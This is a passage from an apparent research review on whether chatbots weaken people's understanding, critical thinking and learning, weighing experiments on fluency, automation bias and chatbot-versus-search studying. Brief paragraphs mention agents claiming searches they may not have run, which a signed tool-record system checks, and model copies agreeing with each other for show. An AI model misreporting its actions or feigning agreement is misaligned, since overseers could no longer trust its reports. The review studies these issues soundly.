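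Experiments with generative AI support parts of this account. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who compared human and AI versions of a text found the AI version easier to read about 70% of the time. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people gave fluent falsehoods an average rating of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. But neither experiment changed only how easy a statement was to read, as Reber and Schwarz did. People may have failed to spot the falsehoods because they didn't know the facts.

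Better evidence shows that people are swayed by how much a chatbot explains. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from models that are now old and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This differs somewhat from the fluency effect, because a long text takes more effort to read. Jones and colleagues also compared full discussions with a bare message that a certain answer was correct. The message changed 17% of students' minds and the discussions changed 42%, so much of the persuasion came from the reasons, or at least from the talking.

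Short explanations can mislead too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a brief summary of the AI's reasoning. People who had no idea how to solve it did better with explanations than without. Perhaps summaries are most misleading to readers who know just enough to find them convincing.

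A second reason is that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next, they had to write a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work. When they rated their understanding again, their scores fell. People were more overconfident about mechanisms than about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

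People can think they understand a zipper, for example, when they don't. Most have used one thousands of times and can picture the slider and the teeth, so they have plenty to draw on when asked whether they understand it. They may be mistaking knowing how to use it for knowing how it works, a possibility that *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises. They don't discover that they can't explain what the slider does to the teeth until they have to write it down. Someone who can't name the capital of Bolivia, by contrast, usually notices straight away.

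A reader of an AI explanation is in a similar position, except that the text contains the missing steps. She can follow each one and feel that she could have supplied it herself. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found something like this with search engines in 2015. People who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to explain unrelated things. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with versions designed to make students think more. Students who used the standard one felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Felt and actual understanding were closest among students using a version built around explaining things to one's future self. This fits Rozenblit and Keil's finding that having to explain something shows people how much less they understand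 than they thought. The illusion isn't inevitable, though, since students in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes judged their own gains accurately.

### What a finished answer leaves out

When the analyst searched for herself, she read the methods because it bothered her that the five studies disagreed. Psychologists who distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, as Shaw and Nave do, hold that people usually switch to the slow kind when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. A synthesis can remove the conflict before anyone sees it. Even if it includes the phrase "the evidence is mixed", the reader doesn't see two studies that can't both be right, so nothing prompts her to find out why they disagree.

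People may be less likely to check sources when an AI's answer smooths over disagreement among them. This is plausible, but the evidence is only indirect. In the closest study, *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed a scientific text along a chain of about a hundred steps. Readers found the final version more credible and more confidently written than the original, even when the original had been full of hedges, although their willingness to act on it did not increase to the same extent. This finding concerns the loss of doubt rather than disagreement, and few people read text that has been rewritten a hundred times. To test the argument directly, researchers would need to give people the same conclusion with the disagreement either spelled out or smoothed over, and count how many opened the sources.

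Psychologists also knew before chatbots that people tend to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this automation bias in the 1990s. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people followed wrong instructions from an automated aid even though their instruments showed otherwise. They also missed problems that the aid did not flag. The aid seems to make checking other sources feel unnecessary, since users assume it has already checked them. In later work, the same researchers found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, much as payment reduced reliance on AI in the newer experiments.

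There is fairly direct evidence that people give way to generative AI even when they have evidence against its answer. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the contradicting evidence was in the question, because the prices didn't add up. In the harder version of Jones and colleagues' experiment, it was in the students' own heads. It is less certain that people give way because the adviser is a machine. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but the AI's arguments may simply have been better.

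Knowing something about a subject helps people notice a bad argument. In the first discussion, before the chatbot had a track record, and on questions students felt sure about, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it didn't. But people consult chatbots mostly about things they don't know.

### Epistemia

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation. (Quattrociocchi and Capraro also worked on the film experiments.) Because a chatbot returns one finished answer instead of documents to compare, its user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". They think this is harmful even when every answer is right, because the user skips the evaluation.

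They combine this claim about people with a stronger one about machines. They argue that a language model picks each word according to what is likely to come next in human text, and that it cannot test, doubt or retract a claim but must always produce something. In their view, larger models write better but still lack these abilities. They say that connecting models to documents and other software makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

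The claim about machines was doubtful even for older models. Steyvers and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models assigned to their own answers, which users normally don't see. These probabilities partly tracked whether the answers were right, and did so better than the judgments of people who read only the explanations. When the researchers made the wording reflect the probabilities, so that low-probability answers sounded unsure, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities therefore contained some information about the models' reliability that the default wording left out.

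Systems in 2026 can also search for documents, read them, and run the programs they write to see whether they fail. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that keeps a signed record of every tool an AI agent uses and compares the agent's statements with that record. If the agent reports that a search found nothing, the system can check whether the agent ran the search. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that these checks come from outside the language model. That is true, but people use the whole system, and checking something with an outside tool still counts as checking it, as when a scientist measures temperature with a thermometer.

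How much checking is possible depends on the question. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but there is no similar test for whether an injection helps recent knee injuries. Developers often have a second model, or the same one again, review the answer. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) warns that copies of one model tend to agree with each other for show, and *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a model's approval of another model's claim adds no evidence, because neither has observed anything new. This second argument goes too far, because a colleague who notices that a trial in the analyst's draft had no comparison group has found a real error without observing anything new. A model can do the same if it doesn't share the first model's blind spot.

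Newer models also still answer when they shouldn't. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were often right on most of the questions, but all three failed the hardest one, which was about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. It is therefore wrong to claim that the systems people now use have no means of verification, though their checks are inconsistent.

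The claim about people would hold even if a system weighed all five knee trials correctly and had every sentence checked, because the analyst still wouldn't have done the evaluation. But "harm" seems too strong a word for some cases, since she loses something only if she needed to be able to judge the evidence herself.

### Scientists and office workers

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied the illusion of explanatory depth to science. They reviewed proposals for using AI at each stage of research, from reading the literature and standing in for human participants to analysing data and judging papers. They warned that scientists who rely on such tools may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do. These scientists may also believe that they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that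 AI can test, or that AI is objective when it reflects its makers' views and its training data. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, scientists could produce more research but understand less about what they study.

Their article is an argument, not an experiment, about risks to a whole field that a test of individual scientists might miss. Suppose every laboratory used the same system to summarise the literature on knee injections. Each summary might be good, but a question the system tended to leave out would be missing from all of them, even though no scientist had been careless.

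Later writers have treated illusions of understanding as a more general problem in science. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access becomes easier. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, with or without AI, but doubts that this means scientists generally suffer from illusions. A scientist who treats every explanation as provisional knows that her understanding is incomplete. Heck recommends that researchers write down their predictions before collecting data and turn their theories into formal models. Like asking someone to write out how a zipper works, both can expose gaps in understanding, because a vague step becomes obvious when it has to go into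 an equation. Researchers can do both and still use AI, though they might miss the benefit if a chatbot writes the equation.

The most cited evidence on ordinary office work is a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. The 319 participants, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, gave 936 examples of real tasks. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Many also said their thinking had shifted from finding information and writing towards checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

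This agrees with Shaw and Nave's finding about trust, but it doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Self-reports are also a poor measure of checking, because someone who accepts an answer without thinking about it has little to remember. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-assessment questionnaire that draws on Lee and colleagues' work, asks people how often they check an AI's facts against an independent source, but also gives them a claim to evaluate.

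## Do people learn less from a ready-made synthesis than from comparing sources?

Lee and colleagues asked office workers how much they had thought about a task, but not what they had learned from it. Other researchers have taken the AI away and tested what people could then write or answer, with conflicting results. In the largest set of experiments, people learned less from a chatbot than from web links, but in one of the most closely supervised experiments, students learned more when they could use a chatbot.

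### Advice for a friend

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, online and in the laboratory, with 10,462 people. In most of them, participants were randomly assigned to learn about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot like ChatGPT or the links from an ordinary Google search. They could prompt or click for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

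The chatbot users spent less time with what they found and felt that they had learned less. Their advice was shorter and more generic, with fewer facts. infoDOCKET's *AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 other people then read advice without knowing its source. These readers found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun call the chatbot users' knowledge "shallower" on the basis of these findings.

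The chatbot's choice of facts can't explain the whole difference in learning. A Google search on vegetable gardens turns up several sources, while ChatGPT gives one list, so the chatbot may have shown people less. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, describes two versions of the experiment that deal with this. In one, both groups saw the same facts. In the other, everyone used Google, but some read the usual links and others read AI Overview, the summary Google places above them. The people who worked from links still did better. In a further version, which Melumad describes in a ScienceAlert article, the chatbot's synthesis came with live web links, but people mostly didn't bother with them after reading the synthesis.

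None of this evidence separates the effect of reading a synthesis from the effect of spending less time on the subject. Someone who spends fifteen minutes on garden blogs puts the facts together herself, but she also spends more time than someone who reads a finished list in two minutes. If people normally stop once they have a synthesis, the lost time is part of the synthesis's effect. But a teacher who kept students at their desks for the full fifteen minutes might get a different result.

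Writing advice is a reasonable test of understanding in that the writer has to decide what matters and put it in her own words, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. But a person who knows a lot about soil can still write only three lines, particularly if nothing depends on them. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice and that the friend was often imaginary, although the result held in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants. Readers judged how informative the advice seemed, not whether it was right. The task also didn't require anyone to handle a new case, such as a plot that gets only two hours of sun. A rating of advice can't be converted into an amount of knowledge, so the experiments are much better evidence of a loss than of its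 size.

The self-reports are even harder to interpret, since people may judge how much they learned by how hard they worked. In Melumad and Yun's work, chatbot users' ratings of themselves at least pointed in the same direction as their readers' ratings. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, users of the standard chatbot were overconfident. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* similarly describes undergraduates using ChatGPT who reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students using traditional methods.

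The same article describes an experiment closer to the analyst's problem with the knee injections. Matthias Stadler and colleagues had students use either ChatGPT or a search engine to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are dangerous, which is a scientific controversy. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding, but the search users' arguments suggested that they had explored the question more deeply. This agrees with Melumad and Yun, on a question where the sources do disagree.

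Outside experiments, people don't necessarily explore less online once they have a chatbot. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied web browsing records and found that language model use was associated with greater individual exploration. They did not test what anyone learned, and curious people may be more likely to take up chatbots. Still, many people ask chatbots things they would otherwise never have looked up.

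### When access to AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received an introductory text and could use the web. One group could also use AI, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) already open on their screens. The other group could not use AI, and two proctors monitored each room. All the students then took a five-question test without any help. They came back a week later, not knowing that they would take another test and write another essay, both without AI.

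The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. These figures come from the October revision. In July, Contractor and Reyes had reported gains of 6.7 and 5.1 points. The gain after a week is uncertain. If access to AI made no difference, a gap at least that big would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

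Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit using forbidden resources during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating didn't affect the result from a week later, though that result is less precise. However, all these averages include the students who were allowed to use AI but never opened it, about 30% of the group. For those who used it, Contractor and Reyes estimate gains of 10.4 points on the first test and 5.5 on the second.

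The essays contrast most directly with Melumad and Yun's finding that chatbot users put fewer facts into their advice. Writing without AI a week later, the students who had been allowed to use it produced essays that graders rated 0.24 SD better, with the largest gain (0.35 SD) in the use of evidence and examples. The overall gain in essay quality is about as uncertain as the gain on the second test, but nothing in the essays suggests that these students knew less.

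A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT logs and grouped the users by whether they had it explain concepts, write text for them, or both. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Used AI for | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay with AI | Essay without AI, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
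| Writing text | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |

The students who only had text written for them handed in by far the best essays but showed no gain in knowledge a week later. This is what one would expect if the learning comes from doing the work, but it is weak evidence because there were only seven such students. Their score on the second test is compatible with anything from a loss of a full standard deviation to a gain of half of one. Access to AI was assigned at random, but students chose how to use it, and these seven were unusual from the start. Before reading anything, they got 42.9% of the questions on their topic right, compared with 26.5% for the students who went on to ask for explanations.

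The sorting of students by how they used AI is also unreliable. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same logs, it put 18 students in the writing group instead of seven. In the July version, 32% of the AI users counted as having the work done for them. In the October version, which used the research assistant's labels and a separate group for mixed use, 9% did. The mixed users had AI write some of their text and still did at least as well on both tests as those who only asked for explanations. With 20 students that could easily be luck, but it suggests that students can let a chatbot draft a few paragraphs and still learn, as long as they also use it to find out what the paragraphs mean.

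Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their scores on the second test, or would have changed them if they had been allowed to use it. Students who had used AI estimated 3.0 points, close to the actual figure of 3.9, while those without it estimated 25.5. Students who expect a chatbot to improve their results greatly may be more tempted to rely on one than students who have tried it for the same task.

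This was a selective college where most students already used AI, and the model was old even when the results came out. But other experiments also favour AI on average. Contractor and Reyes estimate an average effect of 0.19 SD in favour of AI across 14 other randomised experiments with students, many of them on practising problems. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* gives a higher average (0.53), with very low certainty. One of the 14 experiments, by Kavadella and colleagues, comes close to comparing the analyst's two ways of working. Dental students in Cyprus did an assignment on radiation biology with either ChatGPT or a conventional literature search. Seventy of them took an unannounced test without help, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.52 SD higher. In another, by Fischer and colleagues, students in Berlin who read economics textbook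 excerpts with an AI tutor did 0.34 SD better than students who had only the textbook. So synthesised answers don't always teach less than sources, even when students are tested without AI.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, got the opposite result at a Brazilian university. He gave 120 business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, used ChatGPT. The other half could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and web search, but not AI. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them all back without telling them why and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5% (d = 0.68).

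That is a big difference, and the long delay makes it more relevant to real life than a same-day test. But only 85 of the 120 students turned up. Similar numbers stayed in each group (43 and 42), which helps, but the kinds of students who stayed may still have differed between groups. Nobody checked whether the second group really avoided AI, though this is less of a worry because, if AI does harm memory, secret use would have made the gap smaller.

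The content of the test is a more serious problem. Barcaui assigned each student one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly. Much of it may therefore have concerned topics that a student had met mainly in classmates' presentations, so how she prepared her own would have made no difference there. Barcaui also didn't test the students when the two weeks ended. His curves show the ChatGPT users forgetting faster, but both curves start from an assumed score of 100%. The ChatGPT users may just as well have learned less in the first place.

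Students who could use ChatGPT reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. Barcaui adjusted for study time, still found a gap of 6.5 percentage points in test scores, and concludes that ChatGPT did harm beyond reducing study time. The evidence for this is weak because few ChatGPT users can have studied for as long as a typical student in the other group, which makes the adjustment mostly guesswork. The published figures for study time are also inconsistent. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a t-statistic, which compares a gap with its margin of error, of about 10.8, but Barcaui reports 4.92. A safer reading is that students who could use ChatGPT spent a little over half as long on the assignment and did worse on a test six weeks later.

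### Better essays, no more knowledge

In the summer of 2023, according to KQED, researchers from China and Australia led by Yizhou Fan brought 117 Chinese students into a laboratory to see how they used ChatGPT for English writing. Some students had ChatGPT, some could chat with a human expert, some had writing-analysis tools, and the rest had no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but their knowledge gains did not differ measurably from those of the other groups, and they were about equally good at applying what they had learned elsewhere.

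The team also tracked how the students worked and found that the groups differed in how often, and in what order, they did things like planning and checking. This finding gave rise to the phrase "metacognitive laziness". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, for example noticing that a paragraph doesn't answer the question. A metacognitively lazy student leaves that to the AI. Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, is sceptical of the experiment's design but finds the concept useful, because a student who hands over some of the work may become passive about the rest.

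The idea is plausible, but "laziness" is a strong word for these results. Afterwards, the ChatGPT users were as motivated as the other students and had learned about as much. With fewer than 30 students per group on average, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 SD or more, so a moderate loss may have gone unnoticed. It is still good evidence that the quality of people's output (Y) can rise without their knowledge gain (ΔK) rising too.

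A pilot from the same year, *Experimental Evidence on Negative Impact of Generative AI on Scientific Learning Outcomes* (Ju, 2023), did find losses. It had college-educated participants read academic material, write about it and answer comprehension questions. Their accuracy fell by 25.1% when AI did all the writing and by 12% when it helped with the reading instead. The 12% figure may be out of date, because the models of 2023 were much worse at reading. The 25.1% figure depends less on the model, because a person who writes nothing misses the same practice however good the essay is.

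### The brain recordings

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the study that got the most press attention, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays. The 54 participants were split into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with neither, in three sessions over several months. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

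The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity at different points on the scalp was less closely linked. They felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when they wrote unaided in the fourth session. *PAUSE* notes that Kosmyna and colleagues named this reduced engagement "cognitive debt", which suggests that it leaves people worse off later.

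Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the data but think the conclusions go too far. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the more usual 80%, the same formula gives roughly 100, still nearly twice as many as took part. The fourth session had even fewer participants, and they wrote on prompts they had already seen. Because no group kept the same tool on a familiar prompt, nobody can separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a prompt.

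The brain data also have problems. Kosmyna and colleagues seem to have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If there were no real differences, about 50 of those would look significant at the usual 5% threshold, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how fully the analysis corrected for this. They also point out that a "significant connection" here is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them need not have had less brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT users had more significant connections than the people writing unaided. Weaker connectivity can also mean that someone is paying attention to different things or is less keen on the task.

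The quoting result is easier to believe and less alarming. People find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write, and someone can forget every sentence of her essay and still defend its argument. Kosmyna and colleagues did ask participants about their arguments, which would have been a better measure of understanding, but Stanković and colleagues could find no results for that question. The search-engine group did as well as the group with no tools at quoting their essays. If relying on any outside tool built up cognitive debt, they should have done worse. Having the sentences written for them seems to explain the difference, which fits Ju's pilot and the seven students at Middlebury.

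### Why the results differ

The three experiments that compared AI with ordinary sources most directly differ in almost every respect at once.

| | Melumad and Yun | Contractor and Reyes | Barcaui |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI had | A synthesis, usually in place of links | ChatGPT as well as the web and a set text | ChatGPT as a study aid |
| Study time | As long as they liked | Up to 35 minutes | As long as they liked, over two weeks |
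| Test | Advice for a friend | Multiple choice and an essay | Multiple choice |
| Delay | None | None, then one week | 45 days |
| AI users did | Worse | Better | Worse |

The Middlebury students used a chatbot alongside their sources, while most of Melumad and Yun's participants used one instead of sources. For the analyst, this is the difference between asking ChatGPT what "randomised" means while she reads the five trials and asking it to write the paragraph. Making sources available isn't enough to get people to read them, since people largely ignored the links that Melumad and Yun put next to the synthesis. But the Middlebury students had reasons to keep reading: they knew a test was coming, and each right answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Melumad and Yun's participants got the same pay whatever advice they wrote.

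Time probably matters just as much. At Middlebury both groups spent almost all of their 35 minutes on the task. The students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing (by 5.3 percentage points) and a larger share reading and searching (by 4.4), so most of the time they saved on writing went back into the topic. Barcaui's students could stop when they chose. Contractor and Reyes say that their result applies only when study time is fixed, and that many students in ordinary coursework probably use AI to finish sooner. *PAUSE* cites some large-scale evidence of this, a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. It found that study time on the kinds of problem AI can do fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, and that students later did worse on supervised questions. Other things changed in schools over those years, so this is weaker evidence than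 an experiment, but it is consistent with Barcaui's 3.2 hours.

Whether saving time reduces learning overall depends on how people use that time. A student who finishes her presentation in half the time and spends the rest on statistics may learn more over two weeks than a classmate who spends all of it on the presentation. None of these experiments measured what participants learned in the time they saved.

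These results don't show whether knowledge gained from a chatbot fades faster. At Middlebury, AI users were 7.2 points ahead on the day and 3.9 points ahead after a week, a drop small enough to be chance. The AI users who were 11 points behind after 45 days were different students, who studied a different subject for as long as they pleased, and Barcaui has no earlier score to compare theirs with. To find out whether the knowledge fades faster, researchers would have to test the same people several times over a couple of months.

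The tests also measured different skills. A multiple-choice question about CRISPR requires the student to recognise the right answer from a list, and a clear explanation from a chatbot prepares her for that rather well. Someone writing advice to a friend has to decide what to include. Readers who never had to choose between sources have had less practice at this, which may be why the losses appeared in the advice task. But the Middlebury students also had to decide what to include when they wrote essays in the second session, and those who had been allowed AI wrote slightly better ones. Barcaui's questions came closest to the sixth knee study, since many of them required students to apply a concept to a new situation. A closer match would be to give people a new source that contradicts what they have read and ask whether it should change their minds.

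## What happens to people's own ability after practising with AI?

The Middlebury students were learning about topics such as CRISPR, which people can learn a good deal about by reading a clear explanation. But people get better at solving equations mainly by practising. A chatbot that helps students learn about a topic might therefore still hold them back if they use it on their practice problems.

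### Maths practice in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this, an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to the Hechinger Report, Turkish students in grades nine to eleven had four 90-minute practice sessions in the autumn of 2023, each on a different topic. In each session, a teacher reviewed material the class had already covered, the students practised on set problems, and then they took a test without help.

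The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. These percentages are relative to the average score of the students without AI. If those students had averaged 40 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 on the test, and the GPT Tutor group about 91 in practice and 40 on the test.

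Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Tutor's safeguards "largely mitigated" the harm. But although its users did more than twice as well in practice as students with a textbook, the test did not show that they had learned more. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school that looked only at the practice scores might have thought both chatbots a great success. The students also misjudged the chatbots. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test.

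Students often just asked GPT Base for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues think they were using it as a "crutch". But according to The Hechinger Report, GPT Base also answered correctly only about half the time and used a wrong method on 42% of the problems. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions from the start. The chatbots therefore differed in accuracy as well as in how much they gave away, so some of the harm may have come from students learning wrong methods. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in high-school maths, which would remove that part of the harm but make copying more tempting.

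### What copying leaves out

The usual explanation for the loss is that copying removes the useful struggle that the Bjorks call desirable difficulties. For example, a student adding 2/3 and 1/4 might half remember the rule, add the tops and the bottoms, and get 3/7. This looks odd to her because it is less than a half and she started with two thirds. She goes back, remembers that the pieces have to be the same size, turns the fractions into 8/12 and 3/12, and gets 11/12.

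In about a minute, she has recalled a rule, noticed an error and corrected it. A classmate who asks a chatbot and copies down 11/12 does none of this. Another who reads a worked solution sees the rule but doesn't have to recall it, and may never discover that she would have written 3/7.

This fits the GPT Base result well but leaves the GPT Tutor result puzzling. If the hints had only stopped students from getting stuck and left all the recalling and correcting to them, the students should have learned more than the textbook group. Perhaps they relied on the hints enough to learn less from each problem but made up for it by solving more problems. The test scores can't show whether that happened.

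### Fifteen minutes of fractions

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 US adults online for three experiments. They gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get the right one at once. This ruled out the chatbot's mistakes as a cause of any drop in participants' own performance.

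In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, either alone or with the chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, and they could skip any problem. People who had practised with the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

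That gap is unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues chose whom to include, a weakness they acknowledge. They dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who was bad at fractions could easily pass this filter with a chatbot but not without one. As a result, they dropped 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot. If none of the people they dropped would have solved any of the last three problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55% and erase the gap. That is an extreme assumption, but people who can't solve three fraction problems out of 12 probably wouldn't do well on three more.

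The second experiment dealt with this. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and Liu and colleagues used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups lost similar shares of people (11.7% with the chatbot and 12.9% without). The group without the chatbot now had a sidebar too, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the chatbot did. This time the chatbot group solved 71% of the last three problems and the other group 77%, a difference of about one problem for every six people. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the figures were 78% and 85%, so a difference in basic skill probably doesn't explain the gap.

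The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In one question, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow most commuters down in its first year, while two economists argue that such lanes pay off only after several years. The reader has to choose how the economists would respond to the analyst. Participants answered five questions with or without the chatbot, then everyone answered three alone.

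The table shows how each group did on the final three problems. A negative d means that the chatbot group solved fewer.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | d (solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
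| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI makes people worse at working alone and more likely to give up. The evidence on giving up is mixed. In the second fractions experiment, which was the largest and the best controlled against dropout, the difference in how often people skipped problems could easily be due to chance. Skipping also can't account for the whole loss, because even if people had solved every problem they skipped, the gap in each experiment would shrink by only about half.

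It is also doubtful that anyone lost an ability. Thirteen minutes is too short for adults to lose reading skill, and five questions are too few to teach the people working alone much about reading. The chatbot group more likely tried less hard or hadn't warmed up. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary work feels slower and harder after a run of instant answers, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can manage, but they tested neither idea. Participants may simply have resented doing the remaining fractions by hand for the same pay after a chatbot had done the earlier ones. Losing a panel of old solutions is much less annoying than losing a chatbot that can answer every question.

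Missed practice may matter more with fractions, because people get better at them with repetition. But in both fractions experiments, one of the last three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice. People working alone had either solved it or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many with the chatbot had presumably just copied its answer, 11/20. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore come from remembering that problem. Everyone took the final problems right after practising, so the experiments don't show whether the gap would have lasted until the next morning.

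### Taking answers and taking hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people given a chatbot how they had used it. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. On the last three problems, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65%, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who hadn't used the chatbot solved 89%. People who were never given one solved 77%.

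People chose how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that taking answers does the damage and taking hints is harmless. The 37 people who didn't use it practised without AI, just like the comparison group, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher. That difference must come from the people themselves or, with so few non-users, from luck. If the keenest people ignored the chatbot, the least keen may have been the ones who took answers, and they might have done badly anyway. The groups had scored about equally on the three easy problems at the start, but easy problems are a poor test of who will persist with hard ones.

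A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives only hints. Researchers would still control only the help people are offered, not the thinking they do.

Fan counts three experiments that randomly assigned the help people received, including the one in Turkey. In another, Alsaiari and colleagues varied the feedback that 329 students received over a semester. Students told what to do had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those only asked to reflect. Beginners often didn't act on the reflective questions, so leaving more of the thinking to students doesn't guarantee that they do it. In the third, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise communicating with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. Participants still did the main task themselves, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures,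 a very large gain.

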